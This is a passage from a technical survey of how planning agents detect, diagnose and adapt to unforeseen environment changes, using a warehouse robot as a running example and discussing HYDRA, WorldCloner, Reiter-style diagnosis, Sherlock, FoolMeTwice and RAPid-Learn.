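Most discrepancies in a working warehouse would not affect the agent's plan, but Fritz found that researchers had paid little attention to distinguishing relevant discrepancies from irrelevant ones. One reason he gives is that the artificial problems in planning research usually include only features that matter, so nearly every discrepancy affects the plan.

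Goal-driven autonomy makes this distinction central to an agent's design. The agent looks for discrepancies that threaten its goals, tries to explain them, and may then give itself a new goal. Paisner, Cox and colleagues (2014) write in *Goal-Driven Autonomy for Cognitive Systems* that "not all anomalies are problems". Their agent builds houses out of blocks while an arsonist it cannot see sets some of them on fire. An agent that only protected its current plan would put out each fire and carry on building. Theirs can also infer that there is an arsonist and adopt the goal of catching him, which prevents later fires.

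Whether a change is relevant depends on how far ahead the agent looks. A leak in an aisle that today's route avoids doesn't affect today's delivery, but it may affect tomorrow's. Paisner and colleagues combine expectations from action models with a statistical expectation that the mix of facts the agent observes will stay the same. The statistical expectation can reveal a rise in the number of burning blocks even if no plan involves fire. But their agent observed the current state perfectly, so it avoided the false alarms that noise would cause for our robot.

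Goel and colleagues take a narrower approach. Their agent mostly limits exploration to changes that prevent it from completing its task, because there may be too many possible novelties to investigate. They class a change as a nuisance if it doesn't obstruct the task and knowing about it wouldn't lead to a shorter plan. Like the paint, the leak would be a nuisance in this sense if it slowed our robot on the only route to the shelves, even though every delivery would take longer.

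The agent may get its expectations without extra work, but checking them takes time and resources. To find out whether shelf 7 is still empty, the robot may have to drive there or wait for a camera. Fritz describes three objections that Boutilier raised to earlier monitors: they ignored the time and resources that checking takes, they ignored sensor errors, and they assumed that a precondition that is false now will still be false when the agent needs it. For example, a traffic jam may clear before a driver who is hours away reaches it. Boutilier's own method weighs each check against the time and resources it takes, but it needs the probability of every possible failure beforehand, so it can't handle unforeseen changes.

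### HYDRA's three monitors

Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues (2023) combine several of these checks in HYDRA, a system described in *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds*. It plans with PDDL+, a language for describing an agent's actions together with events and continuous processes outside its control, such as a ball falling. They tested it in three games: CartPole++, a three-dimensional version of the pole-balancing task; Science Birds, a clone of Angry Birds; and PogoStick, which has the crafting task Goel and colleagues used.

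The first monitor looks for unknown objects. In PogoStick, the game labels every object, so HYDRA only has to look up the label in a list. In Science Birds, a classifier uses each object's outline and colours to assign it to one of 13 known types, and the monitor flags the object if the classifier's confidence is below 0.65. This check fails when the classifier is confident but wrong, as when it mistook a new orange bird for a familiar red one.

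The second monitor measures plan inconsistency. HYDRA simulates its plan from the starting state to get the states it should pass through, then compares them with the states it observes:

*C* = (1/|τ|) Σ γⁱ ‖observedᵢ − simulatedᵢ‖

Here |τ| is the length of the observed trajectory, and the bars stand for the distance between the two states at step *i*. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later steps count for less. Mohan and colleagues include it because small sensor and rounding errors build up over time and would otherwise dominate the score.

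Suppose γ is 0.9 and the distances at steps 0 to 3 are 0, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.06. The discounted distances are 0, 0.009, 0.0243 and 0.0437, which add up to about 0.077. Dividing by 4 gives a score of about 0.019. HYDRA's threshold for CartPole++ is 0.009, so this score would raise an alarm.

Simulating the whole plan from the start makes small, steady errors easier to detect. On the wet floor, the robot falls short by an average of one standard deviation per metre, so after nine metres it is on average nine standard deviations behind the simulation. If the errors are independent, random noise has a spread of only three standard deviations by then. But the discount reduces this advantage because it gives the least weight to the steps where the gap is largest.

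Discounting by γ also makes the score depend heavily on where a change occurs. For example, a robot might drive 60 metres at one step per metre and lose 10 centimetres on each metre of a ten-metre wet stretch. With γ at 0.9, the score is about 0.096 if the wet stretch comes at the start and about 0.0002 if it comes at the end, roughly a 400-fold difference. A γ closer to 1 would reduce this difference but let more accumulated noise into the score. The robot could also restart the simulation from its observed position every few metres.

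HYDRA's third monitor, for reward divergence, uses a neural network that predicts the reward for an action in a given state. Mohan and colleagues trained it on about 15,000 examples from unchanged Science Birds levels. The score is the absolute difference between the predicted and actual reward, so unexpectedly good results count as well as bad ones. Unlike a running average of rewards, this method can allow for a level's difficulty, because the network's prediction depends on the level. Like any check on rewards, it misses changes that don't affect them. Its AUC ranged from 0.53 to 0.91 depending on the change.

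### Why each game has its own rule

Mohan and colleagues tried several ways of combining the monitors before settling on a handwritten rule for each game. They also chose the inconsistency thresholds by hand, after looking at scores from unchanged trials.

| Game | What the inconsistency score measures | Threshold | When HYDRA declares a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole++ | Distance between predicted and observed positions of the cart and angles of the pole | 0.009 | The score passes the threshold |
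| Science Birds | 50 points for each shot after which the wrong pigs are alive, plus the error in the bird's maximum height | 10 | There is an unknown object, or either of the other two monitors stays above its threshold for more than three episodes in a row |
| PogoStick | Difference in the number of objects, plus weighted differences in other properties | 2 | There is an unknown object, or the score passes the threshold |

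No single rule would work for every game, probably because the scores have different units and the models differ in accuracy. In CartPole++, the model is so accurate that the score is 0 when nothing has changed, so one high score is good evidence of a change. The Science Birds model is much rougher, and a single pig that unexpectedly survives produces a score of 50, five times the threshold. A high score in one episode is therefore weak evidence, so the rule requires at least four in a row.

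How well the wait works depends on how often the score passes the threshold with and without a change. Suppose it passes in 30% of unchanged episodes and 60% of changed ones, independently each time. The first run of four would then take about 175 episodes on average without a change and about 17 with one. If the model were worse and the score passed the threshold in 50% of unchanged episodes, a false alarm would come after only 30 episodes on average. A designer has to know these rates for each game to choose a sensible run length. A more principled way to combine scores, such as adding up likelihood ratios as CUSUM does, would require even more information, namely the distributions of all the scores before and after the change.

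HYDRA's architecture is general, but its alarms depend on someone who knows the domain. This makes HYDRA less suitable for a robot that will work in a building its designers have never seen.

### Rules that fail twice

*Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (Balloch, Peng and colleagues, 2023) describes WorldCloner, an agent that learns its domain model instead of relying on one written by hand. WorldCloner chooses actions with a neural network and learns explicit rules about their effects. Each rule consists of an action, the range of states in which it applies and the change it produces. One rule might be that unlocking the door while holding the yellow key opens it. In a simple grid world, the rules predicted the next state almost perfectly after about 2,000 training steps.

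WorldCloner then stops learning and checks each transition against the rules. It raises an alarm if the same rule fails twice in a row, or if predictions from the same state keep failing on successive visits. If somebody changes the lock so that only a blue key opens it, the agent will try the yellow key, fail to open the door, and raise the alarm after one more failure. The alarm also identifies the failed rule, which is more informative than a high anomaly score for a whole image.

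This works well when actions always have the same effect. If an ordinary lock sticks one time in ten, and each attempt is independent, two failures in a row will cause a false alarm after about 110 attempts on average. The average rises to about 10,000 attempts if the lock sticks only one time in 100.

WorldCloner's rules can also represent chance by storing several possible effects for the same action in the same state. If "the door stays shut" were one of those effects, a sticky lock would presumably no longer break any rule. But if the lock went from sticking one time in ten to nine times in ten, every outcome would still match a stored effect. Detecting that change requires comparing how often each effect occurs, which a rule about consecutive failures doesn't do.

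Our robot has the opposite problem with the new pallets, because its forks only sometimes fail to fit them. If a third of lifts fail, it takes 12 lifts on average to get two failures in a row. If half the pallets are still the old kind and the same rule covers both, the failure rate drops to one in six and the average wait rises to 42 lifts, because every successful lift resets the count.

### Rough models, random worlds and unvisited aisles

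All these checks depend on the model having been accurate before the change. Suppose the robot's wheels are slightly smaller than in its model, so it has always fallen one centimetre short per metre. After 30 metres, it is 30 centimetres behind the simulation even though nothing has changed. A check with a threshold high enough to tolerate this error will also miss a small leak. An operator could correct the wheel size in the model, but if the model has errors in many places, raising the threshold may be the only practical option.

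A model can also be accurate but too coarse to show a change. In many domain models, the only effect of "drive to shelf 7" is that the robot is at shelf 7. On the wet floor, the wheels slip, but the robot steers by its laser scanner and keeps driving until it arrives. The preconditions hold and the expected effect occurs, so neither check raises an alarm. Only a more detailed model of the drive or a check on its duration would reveal the leak.

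Even a detailed model handles random outcomes poorly if it predicts only one result for each action. PDDL+ models are deterministic, but all three of HYDRA's games have some randomness or noise. In PogoStick, a felled tree yields a random number of logs up to a fixed maximum. HYDRA's model always predicts the maximum, and the agent makes a new plan if it gets too few. This keeps the agent working, but ordinary bad luck adds to the inconsistency score. If trees permanently began to yield fewer logs, each result might still be within the normal range, and the agent could keep replanning without raising an alarm.

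Changes in places that the plan never visits are the hardest to detect, because an agent following the plan has no reason to look there. Balloch and colleagues tested this in a maze with a pool of lava beside the agent's usual path. The lava was deadly at first, then became harmless and offered a shortcut. WorldCloner took more than 25,000 steps to react. A standard reinforcement learning agent took similarly long, and DreamerV2 did not find the shortcut in 2.5 million steps. The old route still worked, so DreamerV2 kept following it and its world model kept predicting that the lava was deadly. WorldCloner eventually found the shortcut only because its behaviour varied slightly.

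The closed aisle causes the same problem for our robot. If the robot's route goes through the aisle, its plan will fail when it reaches the closure. If its deliveries are all elsewhere, every check will pass for as long as the aisle stays closed. The rerouted traffic won't cause a check to fail unless it gets in the robot's way, because the plan contains no other predictions about other robots. Goel and colleagues apply anomaly detection to other agents, using a separate neural network that learns how each type of agent usually behaves and flags unlikely actions. They set its threshold high because false alarms would make their agent explore unnecessarily.

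Veloso and colleagues offered a partial solution, which Fritz also describes. While choosing a plan, their planner records any better alternatives it had to reject and why. The agent then monitors those reasons as well as the conditions for its current plan. If our robot had rejected a shorter route because of roadworks, it would check whether the roadworks had finished. The agent can therefore notice a helpful change somewhere off its current route, but only if the planner had already considered the alternative.

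## Fault diagnosis: finding what would explain the mismatch

When a check fails, the robot knows that its prediction was wrong, but usually not why. If it tries to drive a metre but measures only 60 centimetres, the cause could be the floor, the wheels or the distance sensor. Fault diagnosis is the search for what would explain the discrepancy. In the framework Fritz uses, the agent does this before deciding whether its plan still works. He argues that an agent often has to estimate a good deal about the state of the world before it can determine exactly what differs from its prediction.

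Engineers developed most of these methods to find broken parts in machines with correct designs. When the environment changes, every part of the robot may be healthy while its model is out of date. *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (de Kleer and Williams, 1987) describes both situations. Someone troubleshooting a machine presumes that the model is correct and attributes any mismatch to a broken part, while a scientist forming a theory presumes that the world is correct and changes the model. A robot on a wet floor doesn't know whether to look for a broken part or change its model.

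### Conflicts and hitting sets

Reiter's *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (1987) gives the standard definitions. His method requires a system description SD, a list of components and a set of observations OBS. SD consists of logical sentences about how each component behaves when healthy, for example "if the encoder is not abnormal, its reading equals the distance the wheels have turned". AB(*c*) means that component *c* is abnormal. SD doesn't have to describe how abnormal components behave, so the method doesn't need a list of the ways they can fail.

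Diagnosis starts from the assumption that every component is healthy. If this agrees with SD and OBS, there is nothing to explain, and the only diagnosis is the empty set. If it leads to a contradiction, at least one component must be abnormal. A conflict set is a set *C* of components that can't all be healthy, given the observations:

SD ∪ OBS ∪ {¬AB(*c*) for every *c* in *C*} is inconsistent

A diagnosis is a set of components whose failure would remove every contradiction, with no unnecessary components included. Reiter proved that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the conflict sets. A hitting set shares at least one member with every conflict set, and it is minimal if removing any one member would leave a set that is no longer a hitting set.

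de Kleer and Williams illustrate this with a circuit of three multipliers and two adders. Each multiplier should output 6. The first adder sums the outputs of multipliers 1 and 2, and the second sums those of multipliers 2 and 3, so both sums should be 12. The first sum is 10 and the second is 12. The first adder and multipliers 1 and 2 therefore can't all be healthy.

The correct second sum gives another conflict set. If the first adder and multiplier 1 are healthy, multiplier 2 must have output 4. The second sum would then be 10 if multiplier 3 and the second adder were also healthy, but it is 12, so these four components cannot all be healthy. The minimal hitting sets are the first adder alone, multiplier 1 alone, multiplier 2 with the second adder, and multiplier 2 with multiplier 3. A fault in multiplier 2 alone cannot explain the results because it would have lowered both sums.

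### The wet floor and the healthy scanner

Suppose our robot's list contains a motor M, an encoder E that counts wheel turns, and a laser scanner (lidar) L. According to the robot's model, a healthy motor moves the robot by the commanded distance, and a healthy encoder and scanner both report how far the robot moved. On the wet floor, the robot gets a command to drive 1 metre. The encoder reads 1.0 metres and the scanner reads 0.6 metres.

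If the motor is healthy, the robot moved 1 metre, so a healthy scanner would have read 1.0. This makes {M, L} a conflict set. If the encoder is healthy, the robot also moved 1 metre, so {E, L} is another.

De Kleer and Williams's program, the General Diagnostic Engine (GDE), processes conflicts one at a time. It starts with the empty set as its only diagnosis. After the conflict {M, L}, the diagnoses are {M} and {L}. The next conflict is {E, L}. GDE keeps {L}, which already contains a component from this conflict, but {M} contains neither E nor L, so GDE extends it to {M, E} and {M, L}. It then drops {M, L} because {L} is enough by itself, which leaves {L} and {M, E} as the diagnoses.

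Both are wrong. Earlier methods assumed that only one component had failed, so their diagnosis was whichever component appeared in every conflict set. Here that is the scanner, the only one of the three instruments that would reveal the slip.

The problem is that the model assumes the wheels always grip the floor. We can make grip an explicit assumption, G, that can fail. A healthy motor then turns the wheels by the commanded distance, and the robot moves that far if G holds. The encoder reports how far the wheels turned. The conflict sets become {M, G, L} and {E, G, L}, and the diagnoses are {G}, {L} and {M, E}, which now include the correct explanation, {G}.

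This requires no change to GDE, because de Kleer and Williams let a "component" be a process or even a step in an argument. But someone has to think of including grip beforehand. The robot detects the mismatch with or without G, because the readings contradict the model in both cases, but it can attribute the fault to grip only if G is included.

A gap in the list also doesn't usually show up as a failure to find a diagnosis. Reiter showed that a diagnosis exists whenever SD and OBS are consistent with each other. SD doesn't describe how abnormal components behave, so declaring all of them abnormal removes almost any contradiction. When matching against a plan library, by contrast, an unfamiliar action can leave no explanation.

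More evidence can eventually reveal that the list is incomplete. Suppose that G is missing from it and a worker measures the drive with a tape, which also gives 0.6 metres. This rules out the scanner and leaves {M, E}. If a technician then tests the motor and the encoder and finds both healthy, no diagnosis is left, so the model must be wrong. By then the operators have spent time on a measurement and an unnecessary inspection.

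### Choosing between diagnoses

GDE ranks diagnoses by probability, using only each component's chance of failing and assuming that failures are independent. Suppose the motor, encoder and scanner each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being faulty. If G is not on the list, {L} starts with a probability of about 1 in 1,000 and {M, E} with about 1 in a million. The scanner then gets 99.9% of the total, and the robot would be nearly certain of the wrong answer. If G is on the list with a 1 in 100 chance of failing, lost grip gets about 91% and the scanner about 9%.

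GDE then suggests the measurement that should leave the least uncertainty on average, measured as entropy. The uncertainty between lost grip and a bad scanner is 0.44 bits. Measuring with the tape would remove all of it, because a reading of 0.6 would mean lost grip and 1.0 would mean a bad scanner. Comparing the command with the encoder again would remove none, because the two should agree under either diagnosis.

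A single assumption about grip is crude, though, because if the robot decides that G has failed, it has no reason to trust its wheels anywhere in the building. It could instead make a separate assumption for each stretch of floor, but each added assumption doubles the number of possible combinations, which is why de Kleer and Williams work only with minimal conflicts and minimal diagnoses.

Having a separate assumption for each stretch causes another problem. Suppose the leak covers ten stretches and the robot has slipped on all of them. A faulty scanner would explain everything with one failure, which has a probability of 0.001. Lost grip now requires ten failures, and if they are independent, their joint probability is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. A faulty scanner is again the more probable explanation, by a factor of 10¹⁷. The failures aren't independent, because a single leak wet the whole area,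 but the robot can take that into account only if its model includes leaks.

### Fault catalogues and the unknown mode

An older approach is to list the known faults and their effects, then look for a fault whose effects match what was observed. XFRM, a planner Fritz discusses, sorts predicted plan failures into a handmade taxonomy of this kind, which also includes a fix for each. A catalogue of faults gives more precise answers than Reiter's method. In *Diagnosis with Behavioral Modes*, de Kleer and Williams point out that a program without such a catalogue treats a light bulb as equally likely to be burnt out or to stay lit even when disconnected.

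One example has three inverters in a row, each of which turns a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0. The input is 0, so the final output should be 1, but it is 0. Without any knowledge of typical faults, all three inverters are equally suspect. If inverters almost always fail by getting stuck at 1, the second is probably faulty. The first should output 1 anyway, so being stuck at 1 would not affect the result, and if the third were stuck at 1, the final output would be correct.

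This works only if the catalogue of faults is complete, which nobody can guarantee. When the actual fault is missing, the program may diagnose the wrong one. Early programs could also start taking useless measurements or stop without a diagnosis.

Sherlock, the successor to GDE, combines the two approaches by listing several modes for each component, both working and faulty, and adding an "unknown" mode. The unknown mode makes no predictions, so it can't contradict any observation. Sherlock can therefore diagnose a component as failing in a way that isn't listed. The unknown mode plays the same role as the "something else" hypothesis in plan recognition, but each component has its own.

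The weakness of the unknown fault mode is that no observation can rule it out. If the catalogue lists a scanner fault that makes every distance 40% too short, one drive on a dry floor with a reading of 1.0 rules out that fault, because Sherlock requires a faulty component to stay in the same mode. An unknown scanner fault remains possible, since it might produce any reading.

The unknown fault becomes less probable with each dry drive, because Sherlock treats all possible values as equally likely where a mode makes no prediction. If the scanner measures to the nearest centimetre up to 2 metres, there are about 200 possible readings, and an unknown fault gives each a probability of 1/200. With perfect sensors, a healthy scanner is certain to read 1.0 on a dry stretch. Each dry drive therefore makes the unknown fault 200 times less likely relative to a healthy scanner, and eight drives are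 enough to outweigh the factor of 10¹⁷ in the fault's favour.

Dry drives would not help if grip were missing from the list. The alternative to a bad scanner would then be a bad motor and a bad encoder together, which the dry drives make even less probable. The scanner would still rank first after a hundred dry drives, with "unknown fault" as its mode. An engineer could at least learn from that label that the catalogue has no match, but it is attached to the wrong part and doesn't suggest a repair.

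The extra modes also require more computation. With *k* modes for each of *n* components, there are *k*ⁿ combinations instead of 2ⁿ, so Sherlock focuses on the most probable ones. De Kleer and Williams tested it on circuits of up to 400 gates with four modes each.

### Residuals

Control engineers start from equations instead of logical sentences. *BRIDGE* (Travé-Massuyès and Escobet, 2019) explains how they combine a system's equations until only commands and measurements remain. The result, called a residual, should be zero while the system behaves normally. Each fault makes certain residuals nonzero, and this pattern is its signature. Engineers identify a fault by comparing the observed pattern with a table of signatures.

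Our robot has three such residuals. In the table, 1 means that the residual is nonzero.

| Residual | Motor fault | Encoder fault | Scanner fault | Lost grip | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command minus encoder | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Command minus scanner | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Encoder minus scanner | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The observed pattern perfectly matches both a scanner fault and lost grip, and no processing of these three numbers could distinguish them. If the column for lost grip were left out, the scanner fault would be the only match.

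A nonzero residual means that the components behind it can't all be healthy, so the second row gives the conflict set {M, L} and the third gives {E, L}. Travé-Massuyès and Escobet report that residuals and conflict sets lead to the same diagnoses under certain assumptions. In our example, though, they differ on {M, E}. If a table simply combines the signatures of the motor and encoder faults, all three residuals should be nonzero when both faults are present, so {M, E} is excluded. Reiter's method keeps {M, E} because the two faults might cancel out in the first residual.

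Real residuals are never exactly zero because of noise, so engineers use statistical tests to decide which ones count as nonzero. Reiter's method needs a similar decision about, for example, whether a reading of 0.98 contradicts a prediction of 1.0. In both methods, the false alarm rate and the delay depend on this decision, and all the limits on detection described earlier apply. A small slip may push only one of the two residuals it affects past its threshold. The pattern then matches no single fault in the table, so a known fault can be mistaken for a new one.

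Engineers can also learn the signatures from recordings of past faults instead of deriving them. The system can still detect a fault type that is absent from the recordings, because any nonzero residual can raise the alarm, but it needs an example to name the fault. A robot trained on motor, encoder and scanner faults would detect the wet floor but label it a scanner fault. A test on left-out fault types therefore has to report three separate rates that accuracy on the trained types doesn't measure: how often the system raises an alarm, how often it recognises the fault as new, and how often it raises a false alarm on healthy runs.

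An unlisted fault can be recognized as new only if it produces a pattern of residuals that no listed fault produces. The three residuals here can form few patterns, because one of them, the command minus the scanner reading, always equals the sum of the other two. If one residual is nonzero, at least one other must be too, so only four patterns can indicate a fault. Three of these belong to listed faults, so an unlisted fault would stand out only if it made all three residuals nonzero. More sensors would allow more patterns, making an unfamiliar fault more likely to match nothing in the table.

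### Healthy parts that don't fit together

The forks and the new pallet both meet their specifications, but sometimes the forks don't fit the pallet. Kuhn and de Kleer call this an interaction fault in *Diagnosis with Incomplete Models*. If the robot's list contains only the forks and the pallet, it will diagnose a failed lift as a fault in one or the other, even though each will pass inspection on its own.

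Kuhn and de Kleer object that the obvious remedy, adding every possible interaction to the model, presumes somebody knows them all. It also makes the list much longer, since 50 components form 1,225 pairs before counting groups of three.

The closed aisle suits the method better, provided that the list covers more than the robot's own parts. In the earlier example, a loaded robot drove the whole length of the side aisle, which made little sense for either of its two possible destinations. Four assumptions together rule this out: the main aisle is open, the other robots fit into it, they have only those two destinations, and this particular robot takes the shortest route it can. They form a conflict set, and the failure of any one of them is a diagnosis by itself. If one of the first three fails, the explanation would be a closed aisle, a new model of robot or a new packing station, respectively.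 If the fourth fails, this robot made a detour for some reason specific to it.

When a second robot makes the same drive, it adds a conflict set with the same first three assumptions and a different fourth. Explaining both conflicts by detours requires both robots to have wandered, while each of the other three diagnoses still needs only one failed assumption.

The green wall leads to no conflict, since none of the assumptions mentions colour.

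### Explaining a surprise by an unseen event

An event that happened at a particular time is hard to describe in terms of components and assumptions. In May 2005, NASA's Mars rover Opportunity was crossing a dune and moved less than its operators expected. They couldn't fully observe the ground around it, but they inferred that it was stuck in loose soil and planned an escape. *DISCOVERHISTORY* (Molineaux, Kuter and Klenk, 2012) automated this kind of reasoning.

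The DiscoverHistory algorithm keeps an account of the past that contains the agent's actions, its observations and the events assumed to have happened in between. Each event has preconditions and effects, and it has to happen as soon as its preconditions hold. The account is inconsistent if, for example, an event put the rover in one place and the next observation shows it in another. The algorithm can repair an inconsistency by adding an event, removing one, or changing what it assumed about a hidden fact at the start. Any repair can create new inconsistencies, which the algorithm then tries to repair. It looks for an account that needs as few changes as possible.

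Suppose a rover gets a command to move east, and the model predicts that it will, but the next observation shows it in the same place. DiscoverHistory can remove the predicted move from the account. Events happen automatically when their preconditions are met, so the algorithm must explain why the move didn't happen by finding a precondition that wasn't met. One precondition is that there is no sand pit at the starting location. The rover can't see pits, so the algorithm may assume that there was one all along. The account is now consistent, and the planner can have the rover dig itself out.

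Molineaux and colleagues tested an agent with and without explanations from DiscoverHistory on 25 simulated problems in each of two domains. In the first, rovers crossed a grid where hidden sand, pits and wind each had a 10% chance of affecting a location. The agent achieved 78.7% of its goals with explanations and 65.3% without. In the second, satellites took pictures despite hidden malfunctions, and the figures were 76.0% and 52.5%. When the chance of each hidden difficulty in the rover domain rose to 30%, the agent achieved goals 50% more often with explanations than without.

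These results show that explaining surprises helps an agent, but they don't involve environment changes as defined here, because the agent's model already described pits and their effects. Discovering a pit is like finding the warehouse's fire door shut. If our robot's model included slipping on wet floors, DiscoverHistory could infer in the same way that a stretch of floor was wet.

If the search finds no consistent explanation, the agent discards its history and starts again from the latest observation. This lets the agent keep working but discards the best evidence that its model is missing something.

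### When no explanation works

The agent FoolMeTwice uses that evidence. Molineaux and Aha (2014), in *Learning Unknown Event Models*, built it on an extended version of DiscoverHistory. When the agent can't explain its observations with the events in its model, it infers that an unknown event has happened.

This is possible because DiscoverHistory's model is stricter than Reiter's. In Reiter's model, an abnormal component can do anything, so it can explain any observation. The events in DiscoverHistory have definite causes and effects, so they can fail to explain an observation, which is informative.

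The agent first has to work out when the event occurred, as it may not have seen the effect immediately. To do this, its search can patch an inconsistency with a dummy event that has only the missing effect. Each patch adds a penalty of 10 to the account, while an ordinary change, such as adding a known event, adds 1. The agent chooses the account with the lowest total penalty, and any patches in it show roughly when something unknown happened and what it did.

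The penalty for a patch acts as an alarm threshold. With these penalties, an explanation with eight ordinary changes ranks above one with a single unknown event, even if the eight changes are far-fetched.

Next, FoolMeTwice learns what triggers the event. One of the states in the interval around each patch must have triggered it, and the agent assumes that no state outside these intervals did. It searches for conditions that hold in at least one state from every interval and in no state outside them, using more than one rule if necessary. It then adds the new event to its model. If a later explanation needs another patch for the same effect, the agent relearns the event with the additional examples. It can also abandon a learned event that keeps leading to wrong predictions, which carries a penalty of 5 in the search.

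Molineaux and Aha tested this in two simulated domains, each with one event that was missing from the agent's model. In MudWorld, which is similar to our wet floor, a robot crosses a 6 by 6 grid where each location has a 40% chance of being muddy. Mud halves the robot's speed until it leaves that location. The robot can't see mud, but it gets a signal when it enters a location next to a muddy one. Its original model doesn't include the loss of speed. In the other domain, a satellite's lens breaks when it photographs an object that is too bright. Turning a satellite takes 1 unit of time and repairing a lens takes 10.

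The experiment had ten replications in each domain. In each replication, the agent trained on five scenarios and was timed completing 25 test scenarios before and after training. It was significantly faster after one training scenario, and within five it had made more than 90% of the improvement that a complete model would have allowed.

So an agent can learn something useful from a single surprise about a change that nobody described to it. The experiments measured travel and repair times, but not the detection rate or false alarm rate for unknown events. Molineaux and Aha acknowledge that both kinds of error are possible. The search can run out of time before it finds a correct explanation, so a known event looks unknown. When observations are ambiguous, the search can also find a wrong explanation that fits, and the agent then misses the unknown event.

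The domains were also favourable because they had no randomness. FoolMeTwice can't learn events with continuous conditions or effects, so it could learn that a wet stretch makes the robot "slow", but not that the robot falls 40 centimetres short on each metre it tries to travel there.

Noise would be a more serious problem in a warehouse. If 1% of sensor readings were wrong in a way that the model couldn't explain, and a delivery involved 100 independent readings, 63% of deliveries would contain at least one apparent unknown event. The agent could require several similar patches before it concluded that a new event had occurred, much as HYDRA waits for several bad episodes in a row.

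## Recovering after an alarm, and without one

After our robot raises an alarm, it still has pallets to deliver. It can make a new plan with its existing model, repair the model, relearn the step that failed, or stop and ask a person. These responses require different information from the alarm.

| Response | What the alarm has to supply | What a false alarm leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Replan with the same model | The current state, where it differs from the predicted one | A little wasted planning |
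| Repair the model | Observations that the model fails to reproduce | A model fitted to noise |
| Relearn the failed step | Which step failed, and where | Hours of unnecessary practice |
| Stop and ask | Only that something is wrong, but in good time | An idle robot and an interrupted worker |

Replanning is enough if somebody has moved a pallet. But after an environment change, replanning with the old model tends to produce the old plan. A robot that finds the far aisle closed will choose the same route through it tomorrow unless it records the closure.

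### Changing the model's numbers

HYDRA uses its plan inconsistency score to repair its model as well as to detect changes. Its designers choose which numbers in the model may change, and by how much at a time. In CartPole++, for example, the cart's mass starts at 1 and changes in steps of 1. After an alarm, HYDRA searches as follows:

1. It takes the most promising repair found so far, which at the start is no change at all.
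2. It creates new candidates by moving one more number a step up or down.
3. It simulates the old plan under each candidate and scores the mismatch with the recorded episode.
4. It ranks the candidates by a mix of this score and the number of steps, so small repairs come first.
5. It stops when the best score falls below the threshold.

All of this happens in simulation, so the agent can try hundreds of repairs against one recorded episode. But the number of candidates grows quickly with the length of the repair. CartPole++ has 14 adjustable numbers, which give 28 possible steps at each stage and about 10 trillion sequences of nine steps, though many of these amount to the same repair. Mohan and colleagues therefore also use a "focused" search that only repeats the same step. It checks at most 252 candidates to cover nine steps, but it can't find a repair that changes more than one number.

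The focused search was tested in ten trials, with the cart made ten times heavier after the seventh episode. The planning agent's reward fell to about 40% of the maximum. With repair, it returned to about 100% in as few as six episodes, and without repair it stayed low. One repair added 9 to the cart's mass, which is exactly right. In some trials HYDRA needed several repairs, because a single episode didn't contain enough information to determine the mass.

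They compared HYDRA with a DQN agent, a reinforcement learner with no explicit model. The DQN agent's reward fell to about 20%, but the 2023 preprint describes its recovery inconsistently. The preprint reports that the reward rose by about 10%, to about 40% of the maximum, over 300 episodes, although each trial had only 200. The DQN agent evidently adapted much more slowly than HYDRA, but we can't tell from these figures how much more slowly.

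HYDRA's results in the other games were less clear-cut. When Mohan and colleagues increased gravity in Science Birds, the agent recovered by the 28th of 30 episodes, and the time it took to find a useful repair varied a lot between the five trials. In PogoStick, they made trees yield five times as many logs. After one episode, HYDRA changed its model from 2 logs per tree to 3, and its average score rose from about 10,000 to about 15,000. Three was still far too low, but the search only has to make the mismatch small enough, and even a poor repair can help.

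On the wet floor, HYDRA could lower our robot's expected distance per commanded metre from 1.0 to 0.6 metres. That single number would apply to the whole building, so the model would be wrong on every dry stretch. The closed aisle is harder because no number in the model represents it. Mohan and colleagues leave changes to the model's structure, such as adding a precondition, to future work.

*Coltrane* (Loyall, Pfeffer and colleagues, 2025) searches a wider range of repairs. It represents its model as a program in an ordinary programming language and uses probabilistic program synthesis to look for small edits that would account for the observations. For our robot, such an edit might add a line that makes every drive into the far aisle end at the aisle's entrance. Coltrane then plans with the edited program by Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many sequences of actions and concentrates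 on the promising ones. It also adapts the rules of thumb that guide this search.

Nobody has to anticipate the changes in each domain. Loyall and colleagues report that Coltrane restored performance to its earlier level, and sometimes exceeded it, both in their own demonstrations and in an external evaluation. However, when there are more possible edits, more of them will fit a few observations by chance. A single blocked drive is consistent with a closed aisle, but also with a rule that the aisle closes every Tuesday. Coltrane reduces this problem by choosing minimal changes, but the smallest edit is not always the correct one.

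### Relearning only the failed step

An agent can also learn a way past the problem without changing its model. *RAPid-Learn* (Goel, Shukla and colleagues, 2022) combines a planner with reinforcement learning in a Minecraft-like grid world, where the agent has to craft a pogo stick. If an action doesn't have its expected effects, the agent starts learning at that point. It only has to learn how to reach a state from which the planner can finish the task.

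The agent uses its plan to work out these target states, which are those where the effects of the failed action hold, or the effects of later actions that build on it. Reaching one earns a reward of 1,000 if a plan to the goal still exists from there. If the agent has used up something it needs and no plan exists, it loses 350. It loses 1 for any other step. The agent also assumes that whatever is new probably caused the failure, so it favours new actions and sometimes starts by walking up to a new object.

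In one test, the crafting table is on fire and the agent has to find water and spray it. The table below compares one version of RAPid-Learn with an agent that had learned the original task by reinforcement learning and kept learning after the change.

| Change | RAPid-Learn: steps to adapt, success rate | Continued learning: steps to adapt, success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking trees requires an axe | 2,350, 95% | 98,000, 90% |
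| Crafting table is on fire | 8,610, 98% | 167,000, 90% |
| Trees yield only planks | 6,820, 86% | 68,600, 93% |
| Rubber comes only from a new kind of tree | 28,500, 95% | never settled on a solution |

RAPid-Learn adapted between 10 and 42 times faster when both agents succeeded. Part of this advantage comes from having a planner at all, since the other agent had to handle the entire task with what it had learned. Even the fast times would be long for a physical robot. At five seconds a step, 2,350 steps take more than three hours and 28,500 steps take about 40 hours.

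In *Learning to Bridge the Gap*, Li, Kumar and colleagues (2024) let the agent learn when to hand control back to the planner. They add a "CallPlanner" action to the agent's choices during learning. The agent reaches the goal if it calls the planner at the right moment, but gets stuck again if it calls too early. Because later rewards count for less, it learns to fix the problem in as few actions as possible. In one example, a robot that has learned to open a single unexpected door can pass any number of doors by alternating between the planner and what it has learned.

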